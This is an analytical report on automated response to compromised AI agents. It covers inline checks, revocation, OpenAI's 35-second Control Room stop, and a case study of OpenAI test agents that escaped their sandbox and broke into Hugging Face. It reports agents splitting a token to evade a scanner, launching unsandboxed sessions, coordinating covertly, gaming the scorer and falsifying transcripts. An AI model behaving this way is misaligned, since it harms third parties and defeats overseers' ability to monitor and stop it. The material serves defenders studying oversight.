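| Milliseconds | An inline check refuses a tool call | The action itself |
| Seconds | Software revokes a credential, stops a session or isolates a machine | The attacker's next actions |
| Minutes | A person reads the alert and decides what to do | Later stages, such as theft after a breakout |
| Hours or days | A team works out everything the attacker reached | A return through access that nobody had noticed |

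These are typical times, and each can be much longer. Software can request the revocation of a credential in a moment, but the attacker keeps access until every service stops accepting it. Microsoft calls the time it takes to cut off a compromised agent "revocation latency" and says organisations should measure it. Its report from the year before, Microsoft (2025), highlights a ransomware attack that defenders stopped in under two minutes. That is fast for containment, but more than a thousand times as long as a typical inline check.

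Reaching a person takes minutes even in a well-staffed organisation. OpenAI's most urgent monitoring alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes. A company with nobody on duty at night may need until morning, so an attack that would be a minor incident during working hours can become a major one outside them.

Investigation takes longer still, because an intruder already inside usually has more than one way to continue. In the cloud deletion case, Microsoft found five access tokens issued to the account used to do the damage. Four of them supported deletion, so cancelling one token would have left at least three that still did. The team also had to find the other stolen account, which the intruder had used to explore.

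The ConnectWise attack shows that investigation can lag days behind an attack. No detector could have identified within milliseconds which customers the company should warn. ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October and discovered two days later that someone had gained access to its application identities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 customers by 16 October, and a day later it had found more than 300 with successful sign-ins. ConnectWise began restoring its backup service in stages on 22 October, a week after the first warning.

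### What "millisecond response" means

The harness holds the upload until an inline check finishes, so the attack makes no progress in the meantime. A check that takes five seconds protects the customer list as well as one that takes five milliseconds, provided that it reaches the right verdict and the harness doesn't time out first. In Schwartau's terms, P now includes the time taken by the check. "Millisecond response" therefore mostly means preventing an action as it is attempted, which differs from containing an intrusion already under way.

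The speed of each check matters to the agent's users. Over a run of 300 tool calls, a 50-millisecond check adds 15 seconds, while a three-second check adds 15 minutes. Users facing the longer delay will ask for exemptions, and operators may start checking only a few kinds of action. A fast check can cover every call and hold only the risky ones for a slower check, as in the staged detectors described earlier.

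None of this helps with actions that bypass the check. If the agent has already started a background script that sends data by itself, the harness doesn't hold each transfer until it has been checked, so defenders have to stop the script before it finishes sending the data.

Vendors often blur this distinction in their speed claims. Lasso's *AI Detection & Response*, a product page from a company that sells security for AI agents, advertises a mean time to respond of under 50 milliseconds, a mean time to detect of under 200 milliseconds and session analysis in under 5 milliseconds. It doesn't define when each measurement starts or stops. The first two figures are also hard to reconcile, because the whole process could take nearly 250 milliseconds if the response time starts after detection, and detection can't take 200 milliseconds if the 50 covers both. The two figures may describe different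 parts of the product, such as blocking an action inline and raising an alert about a longer pattern of behaviour.

"Mean time to detect" usually means the average time from the start of an attack to its detection. By that definition, Lasso's figure of 200 milliseconds could be compared with Mandiant's median of 14 days. But Lasso probably starts counting when an event reaches its software, which leaves out any time the attacker spent on actions the software never saw or didn't recognise.

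Vendors can start and stop timing at different points, so two very different products can look equally fast. Suppose an agent requests an upload at noon. One product holds the request and refuses it 50 milliseconds later, so the file is not uploaded. Another product reads logs. The upload finishes within half a second, but the product doesn't receive the log record until 12:00:30. It analyses the record in 5 milliseconds and sends an order to revoke the agent's token 45 milliseconds later. The storage service accepts the token for another ten seconds. Both vendors can advertise a 50-millisecond response, but the second customer has lost the file and the attacker has had access for 40 seconds.

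A fair measurement of containment time would run from the start of the harmful action to the end of the attacker's access. For an inline check, the buyer needs to know how much delay it adds and whether the harness waits for the result. The mean alone is not enough for either containment time or added delay. If one check in a hundred takes five seconds and the harness times out after one second, a system that fails open will let the action being checked through, and an attacker may be able to cause the delay with a very long input.

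Lasso also advertises "zero latency", by which it means no effect on the user's experience. It attributes this to a language model judge that runs 570 times faster than standard inference. At that rate, a judgement that normally takes three seconds would take about five milliseconds, in line with the figure for session analysis. Lasso doesn't define "standard inference", and a much smaller model could account for a speed-up of that size. Lasso also claims 98.6% accuracy. A buyer should ask whether it measured that with the same fast judge, and how many harmless actions the judge blocked.

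## What an automated response can do

A detector's verdict has no effect until other software enforces it. That software may refuse a single tool call or shut down every agent in a project. Stronger actions interrupt more legitimate work, and even the strongest can leave part of an attack running.

### From sensor to enforcement

In the poisoned proposal example, the model issues a tool call to upload `customers.csv` to 203.0.113.7 with `curl`. The harness holds the call and writes a short record listing the session, the employee, the full command and the session's earlier access to confidential data. A detector reads the record and returns a verdict, such as "data theft, 97% confidence", with its evidence.

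A separate program then looks up the verdict in a policy that the company wrote in advance. The policy might require refusing the call at 80% confidence and also pausing the session at 95%. It can set different thresholds for different systems, because pausing a developer's test agent is much less disruptive than pausing one that processes payments. Here the harness sends the model an error message instead of running `curl`, and it pauses the session.

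The software then has to confirm that the action worked. If the policy also revokes the agent's token, a reply of "request accepted" means only that the identity service has received the request. A better test is to try the token on the storage service, which should reject it. For the upload, the kernel and network records should show no connection to 203.0.113.7. If they show one, the data has left by a path the harness doesn't control, and the policy should call for a stronger response.

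Finally, the software saves the event, the verdict, the policy rule, the action and the result of the test. An analyst who finds the verdict was wrong needs all of this to undo the action and correct the rule.

### Synchronous and asynchronous checks

An inline check is synchronous, so the agent waits for the result, while an asynchronous check reads a copy of the event as the agent carries on. If an agent makes a tool call every four seconds and a judge needs ten seconds to assess one, the agent will have finished that call and made two more by the time the verdict arrives. The delay does little harm if the agent was editing a file that the software can restore, but the verdict comes too late if the agent was emailing the file to a stranger.

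The harness can therefore hold only irreversible actions, such as sending, paying and permanently deleting, until they have been checked. If 20 of the 300 calls in a run are irreversible, a three-second check on each adds one minute to the run instead of 15. The harness can check the other calls in the background and wait for those checks to finish before it allows the next irreversible action. The agent then can't upload the customer list until the detector has also checked the steps that led up to the upload.

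### When the check itself fails

A check can crash, time out or return something unreadable. When that happens, a harness that fails closed blocks the action, and one that fails open allows it. If a company's agents make 10 million tool calls a day and the check is unavailable 0.1% of the time, about 10,000 calls a day are allowed or blocked without being checked.

An attacker who can overload the check can act while it is down if the harness fails open, or halt all of the company's agents if it fails closed. The sensible choice depends on the action, so a harness might fail open when an agent reads a public web page and fail closed when it sends out a file. It can also fall back on a cruder check, such as a fixed rule that allows uploads only to approved addresses while a language model judge is unavailable.

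### The available actions

The table lists the main actions in rough order of severity. The speeds are orders of magnitude, measured from when the software decides to act.

| Action | Speed | Can it be undone? | What it affects | What may survive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one call | Milliseconds | Yes, by allowing a retry | One action | The agent, which can try another method |
| Demand confirmation | Milliseconds to ask, minutes or hours for an answer | Yes | One action | Anything the agent does while it waits |
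| Switch to read-only or simulated actions | From the next call | Mostly, though someone must redo simulated work | One session | Leaks through requests that look like reading |
| Pause the agent | Seconds | Yes | One agent or session | Subagents, background scripts and scheduled jobs |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds to hours | Yes, by issuing new ones | Every program and person using them | Tokens that services accept until they expire, and new keys made with the old ones |
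| Isolate the machine | Seconds to minutes | Yes | Every agent and user on the machine | Programs running on it, and tokens copied elsewhere |
| End the whole job | Seconds to minutes | Partly, because unsaved work is lost | Every agent in the job | Work queued in other services, and poisoned memory |
| Roll back changes | Minutes to days | Only if someone kept the newer version | Everything changed since the saved copy | Stolen data, and poison older than the saved copy |

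Blocking a single call does the least damage if the verdict was wrong, but it leaves a persistent agent free to look for a way around the block. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, got an access token past a scanner by splitting it into two disguised fragments and joining them only when its program ran. A policy should count refusals and pause the session after a few. Explaining a refusal in detail helps a harmless agent find an acceptable method, but it also helps a hijacked agent work out what to avoid.

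A request for confirmation holds the call until somebody answers, so the policy has to specify who may approve it and what happens if nobody replies. Refusing the call after a time limit is the safer default. The approver should see the exact command and destination, because an agent's summary may repeat the attacker's false explanation.

In read-only mode, the harness takes away the tools that change things or send data out. But an agent can also send data out through requests that look like reading. It can put stolen text in the address of a web page it requests, and the page's owner can then find that text in the server's log. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the OpenAI model that got onto the internet during training in September needed only DNS queries, the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address, to reach an outside chatbot.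 Read-only mode therefore has to restrict where an agent can send requests as well as what it can change.

The harness can simulate an action by returning a realistic result without carrying it out. Analysts can then watch what a hijacked agent tries next. But if the alarm was false, the agent may report that it paid an invoice when no money moved, and somebody has to find every simulated step and carry it out.

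Pausing a session is a good response to an uncertain alarm because the user can resume it if nothing is wrong. But the pause may stop only the session that triggered the alarm. In one of OpenAI's tests, the long-running model started a second Codex session from inside its own, with a setting that turns off approval requests and the sandbox. A harness that pauses the first session also has to find and pause the second.

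Resuming an agent after a pause can also cause problems. If the alarm was real, the injected text is still in the prompt, and the agent may follow it again when it restarts. Work can also pile up during a pause. In an outage OpenAI described, unrelated to an attack, a protective mechanism had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the changes all ran at once and took several of the engines that run models out of service together.

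Revoking a credential disables every copy of it, provided that each service checks with the issuer that the credential is still valid. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a stolen token with an hour left may keep working for that hour. If the agent uses its owner's credentials, revoking them locks out the owner too. Giving each agent its own short-lived credentials solves much of both problems.

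Isolating a machine usually means cutting all its network connections except the one to the security team's software. Analysts can still examine the programs in its memory, which switching it off would erase. But the attacker's programs also keep running and can still delete local files. If 50 agents share the machine, isolation cuts them all off, so it helps to run each agent in its own container (a separate compartment on the same machine) and isolate only the affected one.

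Ending a job stops all of its agents, including those that triggered no alarm. This is appropriate when nobody can tell which of the cooperating agents the attacker controls. A company can also stop a whole class of jobs. OpenAI did this after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It paused its frontier models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code.

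A rollback restores files, settings and memory from copies saved before the attack. It can't undo the leak of a secret, and it also removes any legitimate work done since the copy. How far back to go depends on where the attack persists. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's *SoK* lists where each type of attack persists, including in an agent's memory, working folder, document index and tokens, in other agents, in the channel that delivers software updates, and in prompts that copy themselves into later sessions. If an agent saved a poisoned note on Monday and acted on it on Friday, restoring Thursday's copy brings the note back.

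### Keeping the judge away from the controls

A language model that reads an attacker's text may follow instructions in it, even if the model's job is to detect attacks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating a model as an untrusted source of code whose output other software must validate before anything runs. This applies equally to a model that defends a network. A sentence planted in a log could cause a model with administrator access to delete accounts or switch off sensors, but if the model can only return a verdict, the worst it can cause is a wrong verdict. A wrong or badly timed response can still do harm, though the policy limits how much. At OpenAI (2026), an infrastructure provider's automatic protection against floods of traffic caused a second wave of disruption.

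Separation also protects the controls from the agent. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model's commands had stopped responding, so it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out, but if it had worked, it would have shut down any monitoring program running under the same account, even though the model wasn't trying to evade monitoring. A control running under another account or on another machine would have kept running.

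A second model can apply this separation to an agent's own tool calls. Coding agents often ask the user before doing something risky, such as running a command outside the sandbox. OpenAI's Codex has an auto-review feature in which another model reviews such calls before they run. In a typical design, the harness holds the call and sends the reviewer the user's request, the recent history and the exact command. The reviewer has no tools and can only approve the call or refuse it with a reason. The harness then runs the command or passes the refusal to the agent.

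The harness has to run exactly what the reviewer approved. If the command is `python report.py`, the reviewer needs the text of the script, because they can tell little from the command alone about what will happen. The agent, or a background process it started, could change the script after the review. The harness can guard against this by comparing the script's hash at review with its hash just before execution, or by running a copy saved at review.

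If an agent follows 2% of the injections it reads, and its reviewer misses 10% of the harmful calls that result, 0.2% of injections succeed. The real rate could be higher, because the reviewer may do much worse on the injections that fool the agent, especially if both use the same model. Tsegai and colleagues found that different versions of one model's triage work tended to miss the same attacks. Using another company's model as the reviewer may help. So may showing the reviewer only the user's request and the pending command, since it doesn't have to read the supplier's proposal to see that a summary requires no upload. But a reviewer limited in this way will also refuse some legitimate steps that make sense only in light of what the agent has read.

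### PocketAgents: agents propose, fixed software decides

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) built this separation into a system that responds to network intrusions. Each defensive agent consists of three data files. A manifest lists the alerts that start the agent, the actions it may request, the fields its report must contain and the number of searches it may run. A prompt explains how to investigate. A context file describes the local network, including which services are expected.

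When a sensor raises an alert, a program called the dispatcher picks the matching agent and gives it read-only access to stored telemetry. The agent searches the records, then writes a structured report in which it names a target and states whether it has confirmed an attack. The dispatcher, which contains no language model, checks whether the report has the required fields in the right format and whether the manifest allows the requested action. If the report passes and confirms an attack, the dispatcher carries out the action. Otherwise it changes nothing and records the reason.

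The prototype also checks that the target appears in the telemetry the agent retrieved, which would catch an address the model had made up. It does this only after the run, so the check can't yet prevent a bad block. The check also wouldn't protect a legitimate server that does appear in the telemetry.

They tested two agents in Perry, a simulated company network, against an attack modelled on the criminal group DarkSide. The attacker scanned the network, moved between machines, set up a connection for remote control and stole files. One agent looked for the remote-control connection and the other for the theft. Both could request only one action, which was to block a network address and port. Each agent ran three times with each of three models, making 18 trials:

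| Model | Remote-control agent | Data-theft agent | Average time to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Contained 3 of 3 | Contained 3 of 3 | 33 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Contained 3 of 3 | Contained 2 of 3 | 58 seconds |
| GPT-4o mini | Contained 2 of 3 | Contained 0 of 3 | 50 seconds |

In the 13 contained trials, the attacker got no further than the first machine and stole nothing. In each of the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files. The agents did best where the target was simple. The remote-control agent had to identify one address, while the data-theft agent had to compare the volume, direction and protocol of transfers with each machine's normal role.

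One successful trial shows why an agent can respond better than a rule. A web server had two connections to the same outside address. One sent ordinary monitoring data to port 9200. The other was the attacker's connection to port 8888, from a process named `splunkd` after a common monitoring product. A rule that blocked the address would have cut off the monitoring too. The agent, running on GPT-5.2, requested a block on port 8888 only.

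Only one of the five failures was a wrong judgement, in which GPT-4o mini reported that it had not confirmed an attack. In the other four, the model's final answer didn't contain a report. In three of these, GPT-4o mini wrote its analysis as ordinary prose. In the fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight properly formed reports during its investigation but left the report out of its last message. The dispatcher rejected all four answers, and the attacks went ahead. Barbieri and colleagues chose not to act on earlier reports because the agent might have changed its conclusion since. Asking the model to resubmit its answer would have addressed that concern and might have stopped some of the attacks.

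A dispatcher that ignores an invalid report avoids blocking the wrong machine, but it also does nothing to stop the intruder. The researchers had planned 18 more trials with three other models, but the model providers rejected the requests before any investigation began. Two of the model names no longer worked, and the third model didn't accept one of the settings. It is reasonable to leave these runs out when comparing agents, but a company that depended on these agents would have had no automated response.

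The blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt, not counting the time Perry took to raise the alert. That would be much faster than the 29-minute average breakout time CrowdStrike reports, but slower than its fastest case, 27 seconds, once detection is included. The models are also old. GPT-5.2, the newest of them, made no errors, and current models rarely fail to follow a required format.

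The trials don't show how often such agents would block harmless traffic, because every trial contained an attack. Attacks are rare among ordinary events, so that rate would largely determine whether a company could use the system. The researchers also repeated a single scenario, didn't try to inject instructions through the logs, and didn't run the same models without the dispatcher's checks. The results therefore support the claim that fixed software can keep control of enforcement while a model investigates, but they don't show that this arrangement improves the model's judgements.

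### OpenAI's 35-second stop

OpenAI's central system, Control Room, can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published nine days earlier, says the system covers all the company's research use of models, including training, evaluation and data processing.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests an identifier from Control Room and includes it in every request to an inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitor or a person sends the identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated, and the engines reject its requests. The stop doesn't depend on the job's own code,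 which many teams write and frequently change. OpenAI has far fewer inference engines than research programs, so it is easier to make sure every engine performs the check.

The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the system handles so many requests that it caches recent authorisations and reuses them for a short time. An approval given just before the halt order can therefore stay valid until it expires. In 35 seconds, a model that writes 100 tokens a second could produce 3,500 more tokens, enough for dozens of short commands, and a job may run many copies of the model at once. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

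Control Room fails closed, so if the service goes down, the engines refuse every request that needs its approval. OpenAI can accept this because research runs can be delayed. Its customer services, including ChatGPT, don't use Control Room and have their own means of taking a model offline.

The stop cuts off the model's output, but CIOL notes that the research process may keep running. A script that an agent has already started could therefore continue to send data, so the company would also need to isolate the machine or block the connection. An engine that skips the authorisation check would also escape the stop, so OpenAI continually searches its infrastructure for unauthorised engines.

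The time limit also starts only when a person or program gives the halt order. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the model's DNS request, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. NDTV quotes OpenAI as saying that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", and staff were unsure whether it should have. If the monitor had sent a halt order to Control Room along with its alert, the model would have stopped within 13 minutes of the request.

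OpenAI has since made that decision in advance for one case: a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has ended a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

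## A test case: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. No person directed the attack. Both companies later published timelines that give the times of many events to the minute, so readers can check where a faster automated response would have helped.

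OpenAI gave its account in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face published its own timeline on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) covers the details.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also provides a partial independent check. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, and the agreed scope excluded its safeguards and its response. They also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models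 involved in the attack, and they warn that they may have missed errors or even deception by it. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it can't show whether OpenAI handled the warnings well.

### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package server.

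Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found they could leave notes on the package server. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Wijk and colleagues. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from the unsolved 198. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

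In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents were looking for clues about the scorer. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags days earlier and passed.

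### What OpenAI saw and did

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that ended the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tests many network ports for a way in | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
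| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of the package server under the agents' traffic | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control, then took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new alert | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity by the package server's accounts | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
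| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, realised that its agents were probably responsible and blocked the evaluation |

The 27 June advice was partly understandable, since an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to probe and attack software, and a port sweep looks like ordinary work. But the responders had also found agents using the package server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network, neither of which was part of the test. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the evening before, and they kept it for another week, until their own traffic brought the server down.

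The response on 5 July would have been good if an outside intruder had broken into the server. Staff preserved the evidence, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known flaw and reported it to the manufacturer. The rebuild also erased the message board, although the leaders didn't know how important it was. Then OpenAI restarted the test with agents that were just as likely to attack the server again.

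By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the public internet through the rebuilt server, and they had a new message board that afternoon. The research model had been in training while the earlier board and internet access existed. OpenAI later found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and cleaning the server couldn't remove the tendency to probe from the model.

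### The break-in on 11 July

On 10 July at 09:41 UTC, an agent found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Someone had left them in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. The agent shared them on the message board, and the break-in followed the next day:

| Time on 11 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:35 | An agent uploads a crafted dataset file to Hugging Face |
| 04:38 | A production server opens the file and returns secrets from its own configuration |
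| 05:04 | An agent posts production credentials to the message board |
| 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 19:53 | Agents gain full control of one of the underlying machines |
| 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator access to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together |

The last two times come from noze, which attributes the final step to an old configuration error that gave a shared account far too much access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from a single worker (a program that processes datasets) to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, measured from the first command at 16:07 rather than from the file upload.

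Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took from 9 to 13 July. The agents took 7,677 of these actions on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. The records begin two days before the break-in, when the agents took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left exposed. They used it as a base for the attack. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base only while it was fighting the intrusion, so its staff couldn't have watched all the actions as they happened.

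The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's workers and copied four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test.

### How Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack

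The agents had about 57 hours between the first leak of secrets, on Saturday 11 July, and the end of their access on Monday 13 July. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that Monday, after the security team had cut their network access. Wijk and colleagues confirm the date from the agents' transcripts, which show agents discovering that their stolen keys no longer worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* gives 16 July as the date of containment, but that is when Hugging Face announced the incident.

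Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security telemetry, and it discovered the attack when this system connected several individually weak signals. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem with the Cloud Security Alliance, explains on the website of the training company SANS that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation.

Connecting the signals didn't bring a quick response. noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools had detected something, but the alert's severity didn't rise as it should have. TechTrenches adds that the alert never reached the on-call team. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

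The attack had already weakened at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis by Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. OpenAI didn't yet know about the break-in, so this can't have been a response to it. Activity on the message board fell sharply, although the remaining agents went on to copy source code early on 13 July. Hugging Face seems to have been partly lucky, and stopping the agents where they ran seems to have been an effective way to slow the attack.

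### Why commercial models refused to help

After the attack, Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had taken. It first tried using commercial language models to read the attack logs, which contained more than 17,000 events. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic.

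The filters had difficulty telling investigators from attackers, because someone who wants to understand a piece of malicious code may send the same text as someone who wants to improve it. A filter can't determine from the code who sent it or what they plan to do with the answer. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble in their own investigation until OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without its hacking classifiers. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security users, which addresses the problem of identity for organisations that join before they need access.

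Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the team found the rest after decoding the agents' traffic. Relying on the first search alone could have left many stolen credentials working.

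The refusals obstructed the investigation, but nothing here shows that they delayed Hugging Face in cutting the agents off. Anthropic's safeguards also blocked some of Zhang and colleagues' audit requests, so refusals could delay an automated responder during an attack. Lee recommends testing a suitable open-weight model before an incident. As TechTrenches points out, Hugging Face could set one up at short notice because running models is its business. Few other companies could do the same on a weekend.

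The agents had scattered code from the test across Hugging Face's machines. Lee reports that even with the model's help, responders couldn't distinguish this code from real malware built to hide on a system. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies.

### How the companies discovered it was the same incident

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public announcement, as a customer worried about its own data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face also found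 the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its own investigation.

Each company had lacked the other's records. Hugging Face could see the actions but didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI had transcripts in which agents discussed attacking Hugging Face by name, but nobody had read them to look for attacks. One agent had noted that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token". A monitor that read those transcripts as the agents wrote them could have immediately identified the target and the agents responsible.

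### Would an automatic block have stopped it?

No person could have reviewed the crafted file in the three minutes before it exposed Hugging Face's secrets. An inline check might have stopped it, and holding a new dataset for a few seconds would have inconvenienced hardly anyone. But the agents were exploiting a flaw that Hugging Face didn't know about, and this first step didn't run any code on the server, so a rule about unexpected programs would have missed it. A check on the server's reply would have had a better chance, because it could have withheld any reply that contained an access key.

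Blocking that file would still have stopped only one attempt. Hundreds of agents were sharing what they learned, and later the same day one of them found a separate way to make Hugging Face's servers leak data. An automatic block would have needed follow-up, such as suspending the account that uploaded the file and paging someone to investigate.

There was time for that follow-up, because more than 11 hours passed between the first leak of secrets and the first command on a Hugging Face server. The agents took another six and a half hours to get administrator access to several clusters. If the leak had set off an alert that reached someone within 15 minutes, that person could have revoked the exposed credentials and shut down the vulnerable service before the agents ran anything. The failure to page someone that weekend probably contributed more to the damage than the lack of a millisecond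 response.

Hugging Face could have had an even earlier warning, because agents tested the 14 leaked user credentials on 10 July, about 19 hours before the break-in. Lee recommends planting fake credentials because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. A fake credential in the same public dataset as the real ones might have alerted Hugging Face when an agent tried it, though it wouldn't have revealed how the agents planned to get in. Hugging Face could also have searched its public datasets for real credentials and had them revoked, which doesn't require a detector.

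A fast automatic stop would have helped most at OpenAI on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. A pause at 12:04 could have prevented what the agents did between those times: they read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials, including some belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool, took full control of a host machine, and created a new administrator account.

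But software would have needed a way to identify what to pause. The alert concerned accounts on the package server, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only after investigating. Software could have stopped every job that used the server, but that would have interrupted a lot of harmless research. OpenAI's Control Room can now stop a single job, but a monitor still has to identify the right one.

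### Alerts that people saw and set aside

Faster detection wouldn't have helped on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The alert had worked, responders had traced the activity to the right evaluation, and the on-call staff had concluded that it could continue. With a faster alert, they would have had the same evidence and probably made the same decision.

Part of the problem was that staff saw activity that matched the purpose of the test and didn't give enough weight to where it was happening. An agent may use the same techniques to attack its assigned program, as the test intends, and to attack the package server, which is outside the test. The responders therefore needed a list of permitted targets more than a better detector of hacking.

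A team noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, but its observations didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage in a form that made their importance clear. The leaders therefore approved a repair to the server without knowing that agents had been cooperating through it for weeks. The two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August differ slightly on how serious these lapses were. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", whereas OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they "should have".

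An automatic rule might have made up for both problems. OpenAI could have decided before the test to pause any run whose agents probed a machine outside a short list of permitted targets. The port sweep would then have paused the run on 27 June, and somebody would have had to justify restarting it. The rule would have been useful even if it took an hour to act, because OpenAI would have decided when to pause before it had an evaluation to finish. A false alarm would only have delayed an internal test.

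Pausing that run might not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI stopped the evaluations on 5 July, but the agents found a new way out within hours of the restart. To prevent the break-in, staff would also have had to keep the agents offline until they understood why the agents were attacking the server.

### Would OpenAI's newer monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already used monitors that read agents' reasoning for many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it hadn't run them on the ExploitGym evaluations, so the failure was partly a lack of coverage. Classifiers that block hacking would have interfered with the test, but a monitor that only reads transcripts wouldn't have changed what the agents could do.

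The claim is plausible. Agents were back on the internet more than three days before the breach, so the claim would hold even if a monitor had been two days late in detecting them. The agents also described their plans openly. Wijk and colleagues found that they tried to falsify the record of their actions, which they thought the scorer would read, but made little effort to disguise their reasoning.

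At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls with a falsified command or result. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read, but this is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators. A monitor that relied on the transcripts alone could have missed some actions, so it would need to check the transcripts against kernel or network records.

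Hindsight is a bigger problem, because OpenAI had already used the findings of its investigation to improve its monitors' ability to recognise the types of behaviour that had occurred. Testing the improved monitors on the same incident shows that they can recognise this attack now. It is much weaker evidence that they would have recognised it in July, or that they will recognise a different one.

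OpenAI also gives no false positive rate for ordinary evaluation runs. That rate matters because agents in a hacking test constantly write about breaking into things. Suppose a monitor watches 20,000 runs, catches 90% of those that go wrong and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 1,200 runs joined a message board like the one in July, the monitor would raise 1,080 true alerts and 188 false ones, and staff would be right to take the alerts seriously. In a week when nothing went wrong, it would raise 200 alerts, all false. After a few such weeks, staff might treat the next real alert as they treated the one on 27 June.

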